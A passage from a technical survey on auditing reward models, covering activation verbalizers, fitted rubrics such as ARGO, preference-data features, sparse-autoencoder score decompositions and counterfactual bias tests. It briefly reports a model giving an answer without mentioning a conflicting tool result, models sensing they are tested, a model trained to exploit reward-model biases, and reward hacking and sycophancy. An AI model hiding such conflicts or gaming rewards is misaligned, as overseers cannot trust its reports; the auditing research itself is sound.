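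The developers use descriptions as hypotheses and check them with independent methods. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of which features contributed to the output supported this.

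They can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description $z$ to get an edited version $z'$, and rebuilt an activation from each. They then added the difference, suitably scaled, to the target's activation:

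$$\Delta=\hat h(z')-\hat h(z)$$

The model now gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. Unlike a reconstruction score, this test could have produced evidence against the description.

Šekrst and Geld reply that corroboration is easiest where it is least needed. A deployed model comes with no record of a hidden goal, or of a belief that it is being tested, to compare with the description. Anthropic's descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for ordinary use, and tended to do so less when the prompts were more realistic, but a state that merely tracks artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. The editing test is still possible in these cases, since it needs only the activation and the model's output. It can show that the described content affects behaviour, but not whether that content is a belief,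 a goal or just a representation of the instructions.

### Reward models as targets

The works discussed in this section apply verbalizers to language models that write text, not to reward models. The closest case is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models. Natural language autoencoders helped auditing agents find the cause of its behaviour. Because this model is a policy, its activations can show what it learned about reward models but not what any reward model rewards.

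Translating activations into text looks feasible for reward models too. A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, so its activations are similar in form to a language model's. Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracles worked on fine-tuned versions of a target model without further training. The score depends directly on only the last token of a response, so an auditor could start with one description per response, which would take less compute than usual.

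The reconstruction loss would be a poor guide to what matters, however. In the standard design, the score is a weighted sum of the last token's final activations, $r=w\cdot h+b$. If a verbalizer read those activations, the rebuilt activation would give a score that is wrong by

$$w\cdot\big(h-\hat h(z)\big)$$

The loss weights errors in every direction equally, and $w$ is one direction among thousands, so a description could account for 80% of the variance and still leave out whatever raised the score. An auditor could check for this by comparing the two scores, then editing the description and seeing whether the score moves as expected. Bersia and Gaintseva's result is a reason to train an oracle on the original language model instead of the reward model. If the reward model had a bias present in all its activations, an oracle trained on them might learn to leave it out.

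## Descriptions fitted to a reward model's choices

An auditor can describe a reward model without reading its activations, because the model's choices between pairs of responses are evidence of what it rewards. Most methods so far produce a description first and then measure its fidelity. A fitted description instead comes from a search for fidelity, which tries many descriptions and keeps those that best reproduce the observed choices.

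*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) set out an early version of the problem for human choices. A language model reads pairs of responses and proposes principles that might explain which response in each pair people preferred. The method groups similar principles, tests each one and keeps a short list, known as a constitution. Its score is the percentage of pairs on which a language model following it chooses the response people preferred.

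### Fitting a rubric with ARGO

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers applied the same idea to reward models. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which searches for a rubric, a written set of grading criteria. A language model called the grader reads the rubric and two responses to a prompt, and gives a probability that the first response is better. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses, ARGO looks for the rubric that makes this average as small as possible:

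$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{grader}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reward model gives the first response a probability $p$ of being better and the grader gives it $q$, the divergence is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

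The divergence is zero when the grader's probability equals the reward model's. If the reward model gives a response a probability of 0.9, a grader that gives it 0.85 has a divergence of about 0.01, and one that gives it 0.6 has a divergence of about 0.23. Both graders choose the same response, so they would score equally on a count of matching choices. The second grader has a higher divergence because it understates the strength of the preference.

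Each round of training has four steps:

1. A language model, the rubric writer, produces a batch of candidate rubrics. Each usually has several criteria, an explanation of each and a scoring scheme.
2. The grader applies every rubric to a training set of response pairs. A rubric's score is the average agreement between the grader's preferences and the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like those with high scores.
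4. A review of the round's attempts goes into a new prompt for the writer, with feedback on what worked and what did not.

The grader itself never changes, so any improvement has to come from the text of the rubric.

Sodhi and colleagues fitted rubrics to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people who resemble ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A) and the other on the choices of experts who know more about OpenAI's policies (Population B). For Population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels reached about 76% agreement on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to the human labels. The researchers think the reward model smooths out noise in the human choices, which gives the search for rubrics a cleaner signal.

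That explanation is plausible, given how often the InstructGPT contractors disagreed with one another. But the 12-point gap may be weak evidence of which rubrics are better, because the write-up does not specify whether both sets were tested on the same labels. If each set was tested on its own kind of label, noise in the human test labels would lower the second figure however good the rubrics were.

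An agreement of 76% means that the grader and the reward model choose differently on about one pair in four. A capable language model with no rubric would be a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, because it would probably agree with the reward model well over half the time, as both tend to prefer relevant and correct answers. Sodhi and colleagues give no figure for agreement without a rubric, so it is unclear how much of the 76% comes from the rubric. A control like the placebo tests of description scores would address this by running the same grader with no rubric, or with the other population's rubric, and reporting the difference.

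### What the rubrics revealed

The two populations produced noticeably different rubrics:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | relevance and directness | the exact answer requested, with few extras |
| Place of accuracy in the list | fourth | second |
| Apparently rewarded | code and lists, a confident tone, accepting the user's premise | short refusals, a single well-aimed question |
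| Apparently penalised | caution, refusing to guess | menus of options, invented details |

In the Population A rubric, concrete deliverables such as code, names and steps are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues worry that a policy trained on this reward model would confidently supply whatever the user asked for, with errors noticeable only on closer reading. They also consider the preference for accepting the user's premise mildly sycophantic. Neither tendency would be easy to notice in a large file of individual choices.

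Each population saw different prompts and responses, which could also explain the difference between the rubrics. Sodhi and colleagues warn that the rubrics reflect both the people and the material they judged. If Population B saw more responses with made-up details, for example, a rule against them would have been more useful for predicting its choices.

A third reward model, which scored web pages, had learned from human judgments of how pages look. Each pair of pages had the same content in two designs. The fitted rubric put most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken. The rubric led to a recommendation to add a separate reward signal for functionality.

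Sodhi and colleagues note that ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which is too coarse where preferences vary within it, as between a sales report and a legal document. Skywork-V2-8B favours lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mixture of prompts, and a single rubric could miss this kind of preference. Sodhi and colleagues also do not know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric, and then training a policy with the edited rubric, would reliably remove the behaviour.

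### How much of the rule is in the text

The Population B rubrics became simpler during training, and agreement with the reward model rose as they did. In the first 200 steps, the rubrics contained many overriding rules. For example, a response that falsely claimed to have just checked the latest data could score no more than 3 overall. From step 200 to 599, the rubrics relied on percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After step 600, most of the rules and weights disappeared, and the grader decided how to combine the criteria.

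So the rubrics that predicted best left more of the decision to the grader. For example, "be accurate" and "be concise" do not determine which response should win when one is more accurate and the other more concise. The grader has to choose, and the rubric does not describe how.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of combining the same principles in constitutions fitted to human choices. In the first, a language model was given the whole list and chose a response. The second was a majority vote, in which each principle counted as one vote for the response it favoured. Averaged over three datasets and six model set-ups, the two procedures chose the same response only 73% of the time. The language model matched the human choices on 64.5% of pairs, and the majority vote matched them on 60.7%.

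The wording of a principle also leaves room for disagreement. When two different language models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% within a single model. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution should be evaluated together with the procedure that applies it. They also tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones and rewriting others using counterexamples. Agreement between the two procedures rose to 78%, but the language model matched the human choices only one percentage point more often.

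The same caution applies to ARGO, since a rubric that reaches 76% with one grader may do worse with another. A preference can also be missing from the rubric because the grader already has it. If the grader favors a confident tone as much as the reward model does, adding "prefer a confident tone" doesn't increase agreement, so the search does not select for it.

Clifford and colleagues also found that constitutions with quite different content can reproduce a dataset equally well. A detail in one high-scoring rubric, such as Population B's apparent preference for refusals under 60 words, is therefore weak evidence. Preferences that appear in many high-scoring rubrics are better supported. For example, Sodhi and colleagues report that the Population A rubrics consistently rewarded confident acceptance of the user's premise.

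### Describing the data instead of the model

An auditor might instead describe the human choices from which a reward model learned. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Turn each response into a list of numbers with an embedding model, and subtract one response's list from the other's. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair, and a feature's sign shows which response has more of the property.
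2. Have GPT-5 describe each feature from five pairs with large values. To measure fidelity, a smaller model reads the description and marks which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The fidelity score is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Features whose correlation is not statistically significant drop out.
3. Estimate how each feature goes with being chosen, with the difference in length held constant.

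For the third step they fit a logistic regression, where $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ the difference in word count:

$$P(\text{people choose A})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

A positive $\beta_j$ means that people tend to choose the response with more of the property, even when the two responses are equally long.

The results differ a good deal between datasets. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often for harmful content. Witty jokes helped a little on Reddit, but annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset disliked flippant ones. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model may learn from contradictory choices.

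Movva and colleagues checked the features against explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. At least one of the active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features also predicted the choices, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.672, where chance is 0.5 and a reward model fine-tuned for comparison scored 0.766. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance.

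That figure is for the feature values, not the written descriptions. Predictions from the descriptions alone would probably be worse, because their average fidelity was 0.33 over all 32 features and about 20 passed the significance test. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as starting points and advise people to read the underlying pairs.

An accurate description of the preference data can still be wrong about the reward model trained on it. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could learn from these pairs to penalise irrelevant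 material, or to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who ask about it. Both rules fit the training data, and only the model's behaviour on other prompts can show which one it learned.

Preference data also provide no information about properties that never vary within a pair. If the two responses always express equally traditional values, people's choices can't reveal whether they prefer traditional or secular ones. The reward model will still score a traditional response against a secular one, but any preference between them must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the language model it was built from.

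Some features of the data clearly affect the model. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena choices and tested it on a standard benchmark. Its accuracy on safety questions was 8.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then reversed the human choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other subjects. This is causal evidence that these pairs had made the reward model less safe.

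The third step could also use a reward model's choices as labels instead of human ones. The regression would then describe the reward model, though only for the kinds of pairs in the dataset.

### Splitting a score into features

A sparse autoencoder can also work on the reward model's own activations, including the final activation $h$ that gives the score $r=w\cdot h+b$. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, gives the resulting formula. If the autoencoder rebuilds $h$ from feature values $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, then

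$$r\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)+\text{constant}$$

Each term is one feature's contribution to the score. A feature with a value of 2 and an alignment $w\cdot d_i$ of 0.3 adds 0.6. An explainer can then use the usual method to label the features that contribute most.

The formula is approximate, and as with a verbalizer's reconstruction, even a small error can matter if it lies along $w$. Early experiments in 2024 on an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters also left much unexplained. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and including a web address lowered it. Switching off the features responsible reduced these effects but often left a sizeable part of them. Nadaf's paper leaves open how many features it takes to account for most of the variation in a reward model's scores, and lists the measurement as a planned experiment.

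Researchers have tried two ways to close the gap. The first is to train the autoencoder to preserve the score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, add a second term to the reconstruction loss:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\,(w\cdot h-w\cdot\hat h)^2$$

The extra term penalises errors that change the score. Beigi and colleagues' method is for cases where the auditor has only the trained policy, so they apply this to a new reward model rather than the original. They train the new model to pick out the policy's response from a set that also contains four responses by the model the policy started from. In tests where they knew the original reward model, the new one agreed with it on 84% to 88% of pairs. The features therefore explain a close substitute, which can differ from the original in ways that matter. The method also needs about 100 to 500 known cases of reward hacking to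 identify the features responsible, which limits its use against hacking that nobody has anticipated.

The second way is to build the autoencoder into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their design SARM. They train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discard the later layers, and compute the score directly from the features:

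$$r=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a feature's value and $w_i$ a learned weight. The features are the only input to the score, so no reconstruction error is left over. The design does not seem to reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test, compared with 71.8 for a well-known reward model from the Skywork family. SARM still scored 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the autoencoder's encoder, so good accuracy is not strong evidence that the features are meaningful.

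An exact split of a reward score into features is only as informative as the features' labels. GPT-4o wrote SARM's labels from texts that activate each feature. Some features fired too rarely to be labelled, so part of a score may come from unlabelled features. Other labels look doubtful. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as being about communication, privacy and ethics, and found no clear exceptions. But one of the three texts that Zhang and colleagues print for it is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. If the feature responds to such lines in general, the reward model gives extra points for a polite formula, and the label misleadingly suggests that it rewards ethics.

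Zhang and colleagues also tested the feature most associated with safe responses by multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the safe responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for the rest. The score is a weighted sum, so changing a feature's weight must change the score wherever that feature is active. The test therefore mainly shows that the feature was active on the right responses, which is still useful because they had selected it on a different dataset. The larger limitation for an auditor is that SARM is a new reward model, so its features explain its own scores, not those of a reward model already in use.

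*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design with only 256 directions. These are the directions whose features differ most in how often they fire on preferred and rejected responses. The resulting reward model, trained on limited data, did as well as most fully trained ones on narrow tests of truthfulness and safety. A small number of features may therefore contain most of the information needed for one kind of choice, but these features were selected only for their correlation with preference.

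### What agreement leaves open

Fitted descriptions are most useful for finding a reward model's broad order of priorities. If the model usually weighs deliverables above accuracy, that affects a large share of pairs, so a rubric with the wrong order will match the model's choices less often. Rare preferences affect few pairs, which is one reason a description with high fidelity can still omit a serious bias.

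As with length and thoroughness, a rubric's agreement with a reward model cannot show which of two linked properties causes the score. Suppose exactly one response in each pair has a bulleted list, and the reward model always prefers that response. If it is also the more detailed response in 80% of pairs, the rubric "prefer the more detailed response" will agree with the reward model 80% of the time. That would be higher than ARGO's 76%, even though the reward model ignores detail.

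Access to the activations does not solve this by itself. Nadaf computed how much each attention and feed-forward part of two reward models contributed directly to the score, then replaced each part's activations with those from the rejected response and measured how far the score moved. Direct contribution was a poor guide to causal effect. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last feed-forward part made the largest direct contribution but had almost no effect when replaced, while replacing the first one moved the score by 30 points. Early parts supply information to all later ones, so their influence is mostly indirect. The test used only three response pairs per model and did not cover autoencoder features, but a feature's contribution comes from the same kind of calculation and needs the same check.

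Ordinary pairs may also lack the property that matters. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), the question was when the Declaration of Independence was signed, and the reward model preferred the correct answer, 2 August 1776, to 4 July. The preference reversed when the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a note to the wrong answer that it was helpful and safe. Autoencoder features helped to detect such reversals, and suppressing the features that the edits had activated made the reversals less common. A rubric fitted to ordinary answers could correctly include "prefers accurate answers" without revealing this weakness, because ordinary answers rarely come with such notes.

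In both the list example and the Declaration example, the informative evidence is a pair that differs in only one property. For lists, the pair presents the same details once as bullet points and once as prose. *RewardExplainer* goes further by training the explainer on feedback from such single-property edits.

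## When a preference counts as a bias, and how edited responses measure it

A reward model's scores can show whether a description of one of its preferences is accurate, but not whether that preference is desirable. Wang and colleagues therefore define a bias by comparing the reward model with a judge.

### The definition

The comparison uses counterfactual pairs: two responses to the same prompt $x$ that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether they have an attribute $A$. The reward model's preference for the attribute is the average difference in score:

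$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{A=1})-r(x,y_{A=0})\big]$$

The judge, in their work the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the same pairs and picks the better response. Its win rate for the attribute, $J(A)$, is the share of pairs in which it picks the response with the attribute, with a tie counting as half. The attribute is a bias of the reward model if

$$R(A)>0\quad\text{and}\quad J(A)<0.5$$

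There are four possible combinations:

| | Judge favours the attribute | Judge disfavours the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model favours it** | shared preference: starting with a direct answer | bias: three spaces between words |
| **Reward model disfavours it** | missed merit: hedging a wrong answer | shared dislike: spelling mistakes |

Wang and colleagues measured both attributes in the right-hand column on questions about politics. Putting three spaces between words raised the score by 0.41 on average, which gives the oddly spaced response a 60% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred that response in 3% of pairs. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40, and the judge preferred the misspelled response in 6% of pairs.

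In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit a confused reply to the question "Why can cattle fly?" so that it began by stating that cattle cannot fly. The reward score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, and few readers would object to this preference for a direct answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", although a reader who might act on the answer is better off with the warning.

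This last case does not meet the definition of a bias, but only because of how $A$ is worded. If $A$ becomes "states the answer without hedging", $R(A)$ changes sign, $J(A)$ becomes $1-J(A)$, and the same preference counts as a bias.

A more serious limit is that the definition compares only the direction of the reward model's and the judge's preferences. It therefore misses cases where the reward model gives a huge bonus to an attribute the judge is indifferent to, or where both have the same preference but the reward model's is much too strong. An average can also hide the effect of an attribute that raises scores on some prompts and lowers them on others. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring each attribute on one topic at a time.

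### How much agreement a missed bias costs

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 pairs of ordinary responses, and in 100 of them exactly one response contains some odd phrase. The reward model's bonus for the phrase changes its choice in 60 of those pairs. Leaving the phrase out of a description can cause errors in those 60 pairs and no others, so the omission costs at most

$$\frac{60}{10{,}000}=0.6\text{ percentage points}$$

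of agreement. An otherwise perfect description would still agree with the reward model 99.4% of the time. For a description with 76% agreement, like ARGO's rubrics, the loss would be smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.8 points either way for 10,000 pairs.

Yet when the phrase appears in a comparison, it usually determines which response is chosen. An auditor who suspected this could probably detect the bonus by adding the phrase to 100 ordinary responses.

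A preference can also predict many choices without being a bias. He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, favours explanations broken into ordered steps, and they count this as a real improvement in quality. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) report a similar preference for lists in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The reward models they tested preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of edited pairs, but people mostly preferred it too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of pairs.

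A preference that is reasonable in general can be wrong in a particular case. In an example from He and colleagues, the prompt asks for the solution of $2v-24+26=0$, which is −1. One response works through numbered steps and arrives at 24. The other gives 4, with no working. Both are wrong, but RM-Mistral-7B scored the first 2.4 points higher. Removing the step-by-step explanation lowered that response's score by 3.6 points, so without the steps it would have scored below the other. Preferring ordered steps is reasonable when the derivation is correct, but here the model rewarded a wrong derivation for its format.

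### Making pairs that differ in one attribute

Ordinary responses that differ in one attribute, such as length, usually differ in others too, such as thoroughness. Results from He and colleagues suggest how often this misleads an explainer. A language model read one explanation at a time and picked the response that fitted it better. When the explanations came from fully trained explainers, the model picked the response with the higher reward 82% to 92% of the time. The researchers then edited both responses, adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved in the expected direction for only 38% to 48% of the explanations. For the explainer that predicted best, at least 43% of explanations pointed to the right response but failed one or both edits. Some of those failures may be due to poor edits. Two language models rated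 a sample of the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, but one of them had made the edits.

Wang and colleagues also use language models to edit the responses. They instruct the rewriter to change as little as possible and not to correct mistakes unrelated to the attribute. To save money, they use the original response as the version without the attribute, since most responses lack it anyway. Among 17 attributes they checked, the share of originals that already had the attribute ranged from 0% to 33%. At the upper end, a third of the pairs may hardly differ in the attribute, which dilutes $R(A)$. Rewriting added the attribute in 77% to 99.9% of cases. For the final measurements, they use rewriters from three companies, because a result that holds for all three is less likely to be an artifact of one rewriter.

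All three may, however, share a habit of changing more than they were asked to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the danger with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos only to reviews that did. One review, which began "It wsa great", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

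They correct for this by rewriting the response a second time. GPT-4o edited the first rewrite, which scored −5.6, to start with a vowel again, and the score was still −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so the difference between their scores, which is zero, is a much better estimate of the vowel's effect.

In general, let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ one that lacks it. For a response that has the attribute to begin with, the estimate is

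$$\delta=r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

For a response that lacks it, the estimate is

$$\delta=r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

The average of $\delta$ over a dataset estimates the causal effect of the attribute. To see why the unwanted changes cancel, suppose that the score is a sum $g(A)+u$, where $u$ is the contribution of everything the rewriter changes by accident. On average, the difference is then

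$$\big(g(1)+\mathbb{E}[u]\big)-\big(g(0)+\mathbb{E}[u]\big)=g(1)-g(0)$$

This requires that the accidental changes be similar in both directions and that their effect on the score not depend on the attribute. Fixing typos probably meets the first condition. Changing citations may not, because a rewriter may have to invent a source to add a citation but not to remove one.

When Reber and colleagues increased the number of typos, the effect estimated by the double rewrite stayed near zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and a plain comparison of averages moved further from zero. On leading reward models of the time, the plain comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long responses may be mostly an artefact of comparing averages.

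Wang and colleagues use a single rewrite, so an accidental improvement could inflate their $R(A)$. The judge partly guards against this, because such an improvement should usually make the response win more often with the judge too, and the definition of a bias requires it to lose with the judge. The protection is weaker when the accidental change raises the reward model's score but doesn't affect the judge's choice.

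### Explaining a single choice

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) examines why a reward model preferred one particular response to another, which an average effect does not explain. The method uses 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o marks the relevant words in both responses, then rewrites the preferred response to be worse in that respect and the other response to be better. If an edit reverses the reward model's choice, it is called a counterfactual explanation, because the choice would have been different without that property. If the choice stays the same, the edit is called a semifactual, which suggests that the attribute matters less.

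The share of choices that an attribute reverses gives a rough profile of the reward model. One of the three models that Jiang and colleagues tested was trained on harmlessness data, and it was unusually sensitive to harmful content on prompts from that dataset, which is some evidence that the method works. In an exchange about betting on dog fights, making the preferred refusal disrespectful to the user unexpectedly raised its score.

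Whether an edit reverses a choice depends on the starting gap between the two scores as well as on the attribute. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 2 points reverses a choice with a gap of 1 but not one with a gap of 3, so the same preference can look strong on close pairs and weak on others. The fixed list of 15 attributes is a larger limitation for an auditor, because none of them would have led anyone to try triple spaces.

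### What tests of suspected biases find

Fein and colleagues tested for five suspected biases in five reward models. Four of the models are recent and near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

| Suspected bias | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | padding in correct answers to maths problems | the older model rewarded padding, several newer ones penalised it |
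| Overconfidence | a hedge before the correct answer | accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Answer order | position of the correct option in a list | deviations of 2% to 28% between positions |
| Sycophancy | a wrong answer suggested by the user | agreement with it in 24% to 63% of cases |
| Model-specific style | nothing, the responses already existed | correlations with reward of about 0.1 on average |

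The length test compares correct answers of about 171 words, padded versions of about 477 words, and wrong answers of about 184 words. A reward model unaffected by padding should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. The newer models did worse with the padded version, sometimes preferring a wrong answer because it was shorter. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data designed to remove the old preference for longer answers.

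This does not necessarily conflict with the smaller length effects in *RATE*. A rewriter that lengthens a response may add useful detail, while the padding in this test repeats what is already there, and a reward model can score these two edits differently.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. This makes it hard to attribute agreement with a wrong suggestion to uncertainty. The Allen Institute's model agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, but it also agreed with wrong ones 58% of the time, so its agreement with correct suggestions is little evidence that it was checking the answer.

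The evidence about style is weaker than the rest because Fein and colleagues did not edit any responses. They measured the probability each of ten language models assigned to a response, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. For individual pairs of reward model and language model, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude. But text that a strong language model assigns an especially high probability may also be better text, so the reward model could be responding to quality rather than style.

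Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with people instead of with known answers. They used the double rewrite to make 100 pairs for each of five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Two measures then describe a model:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the attribute. The standard is the human skew, which need not be 50%.
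- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority.

Both are necessary, because a model can favour an attribute as often as people do but in different pairs. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to the human rate of about 50%, yet before any repair their choices differed from the human majority in 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

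Miscalibration was 39.4% over all models and attributes. In the four reward models, it was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. All four had trained on the same preference data, so their results are far from independent. In a sample of that data, when only one response in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Training may have turned that slight preference into a strong one. In the edited pairs, the five attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

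### Attempted repairs

Fein and colleagues try to remove a bias without retraining. They average the reward model's final activations over examples with the attribute and over examples without it, and take the direction $p$, of length 1, from one average to the other. They then subtract the part of each activation that lies along $p$:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, nothing remains along that direction. In the standard design, where $r=w\cdot h+b$, editing $h$ this way gives the same reward as leaving $h$ alone and replacing the weights $w$ with $w-\alpha\,(w\cdot p)\,p$. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits only these weights, but chooses which attributes to correct, and by how much, for each new dataset.

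The subtraction reduced the biases for length and hedging. It also reduced the bias for answer order in three of the models. Average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test was 70.1% before the repairs and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards, depending on the repair. The researchers report that this is not significantly worse, but their criterion allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on that leaderboard. A better sign is that accuracy when selecting the best of 64 answers to maths problems rose slightly after the length repair, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

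The same subtraction can remove useful information. One test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for the label "high confidence" and whether it answers the question correctly. The full subtraction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, although subtracting half as much did no harm. For sycophancy, the subtraction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without making something else worse, such as reducing agreement with correct ones. Fein and colleagues conclude that the reward model's signals for agreement and for correctness overlap.

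Retraining on edited pairs is the main alternative. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the original training data, added the unwanted attribute to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the other response. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But miscalibration rose for list structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. With 100 prompts per attribute, changes this small could be partly noise. The researchers' plausible explanation is that the models had not favoured these two attributes more than people did, so training against them made the models favour them too little.

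The newer models penalize padding, which looks like the same mistake. If an attribute always appears in the worse response of a training pair, a reward model can learn to penalize the attribute when the aim was for it to ignore the attribute. Adding pairs in which the better response has the attribute might prevent this.

He and colleagues retrained three reward models in a similar way and, as a control, also retrained them on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On a test of resistance to reward hacking, targeted pairs raised one model's score from 70.2% to 77.8%, but ordinary data alone raised it to 74.8%. Across the three models, ordinary data produced between 60% and 71% of the improvement, which without the control would have been attributed to removing the biases.

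### When the judge shares the bias

Everything that depends on $J(A)$ assumes that the judge disapproves of what people would disapprove of. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often serve as judges. The models preferred the more sycophantic response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. With such a judge, $J(A)$ for sycophancy is about 0.8, so no reward model could have a sycophancy bias under the definition, however much it rewarded flattery.

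These judges are old, and better ones have smaller biases. Among eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate ones changed their verdicts much less often when the two responses swapped places. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. An auditor can cancel this position bias by showing each pair in both orders, but that doesn't cancel a bias toward flattery, because the flattery stays in the response whichever response comes first.

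A judge can also fail through ignorance. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judgment error, such as failing to notice that 7 is not the square root of 36, from a judgment bias, in which an irrelevant property changes the verdict. Its benchmark counts a bias only where the judge chose correctly before the property was added. The paper reports biases both in language models that write out verdicts and in reward models. Either failure can make $J(A)$ wrong, but a more knowledgeable judge fixes only judgment errors.

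Using several judges helps if their biases differ. But if three judges each prefer flattery 80% of the time and err independently, their majority prefers it about 90% of the time, so voting makes the shared bias worse.

In practice their errors are not independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families questions with 100 human answers each, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

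$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

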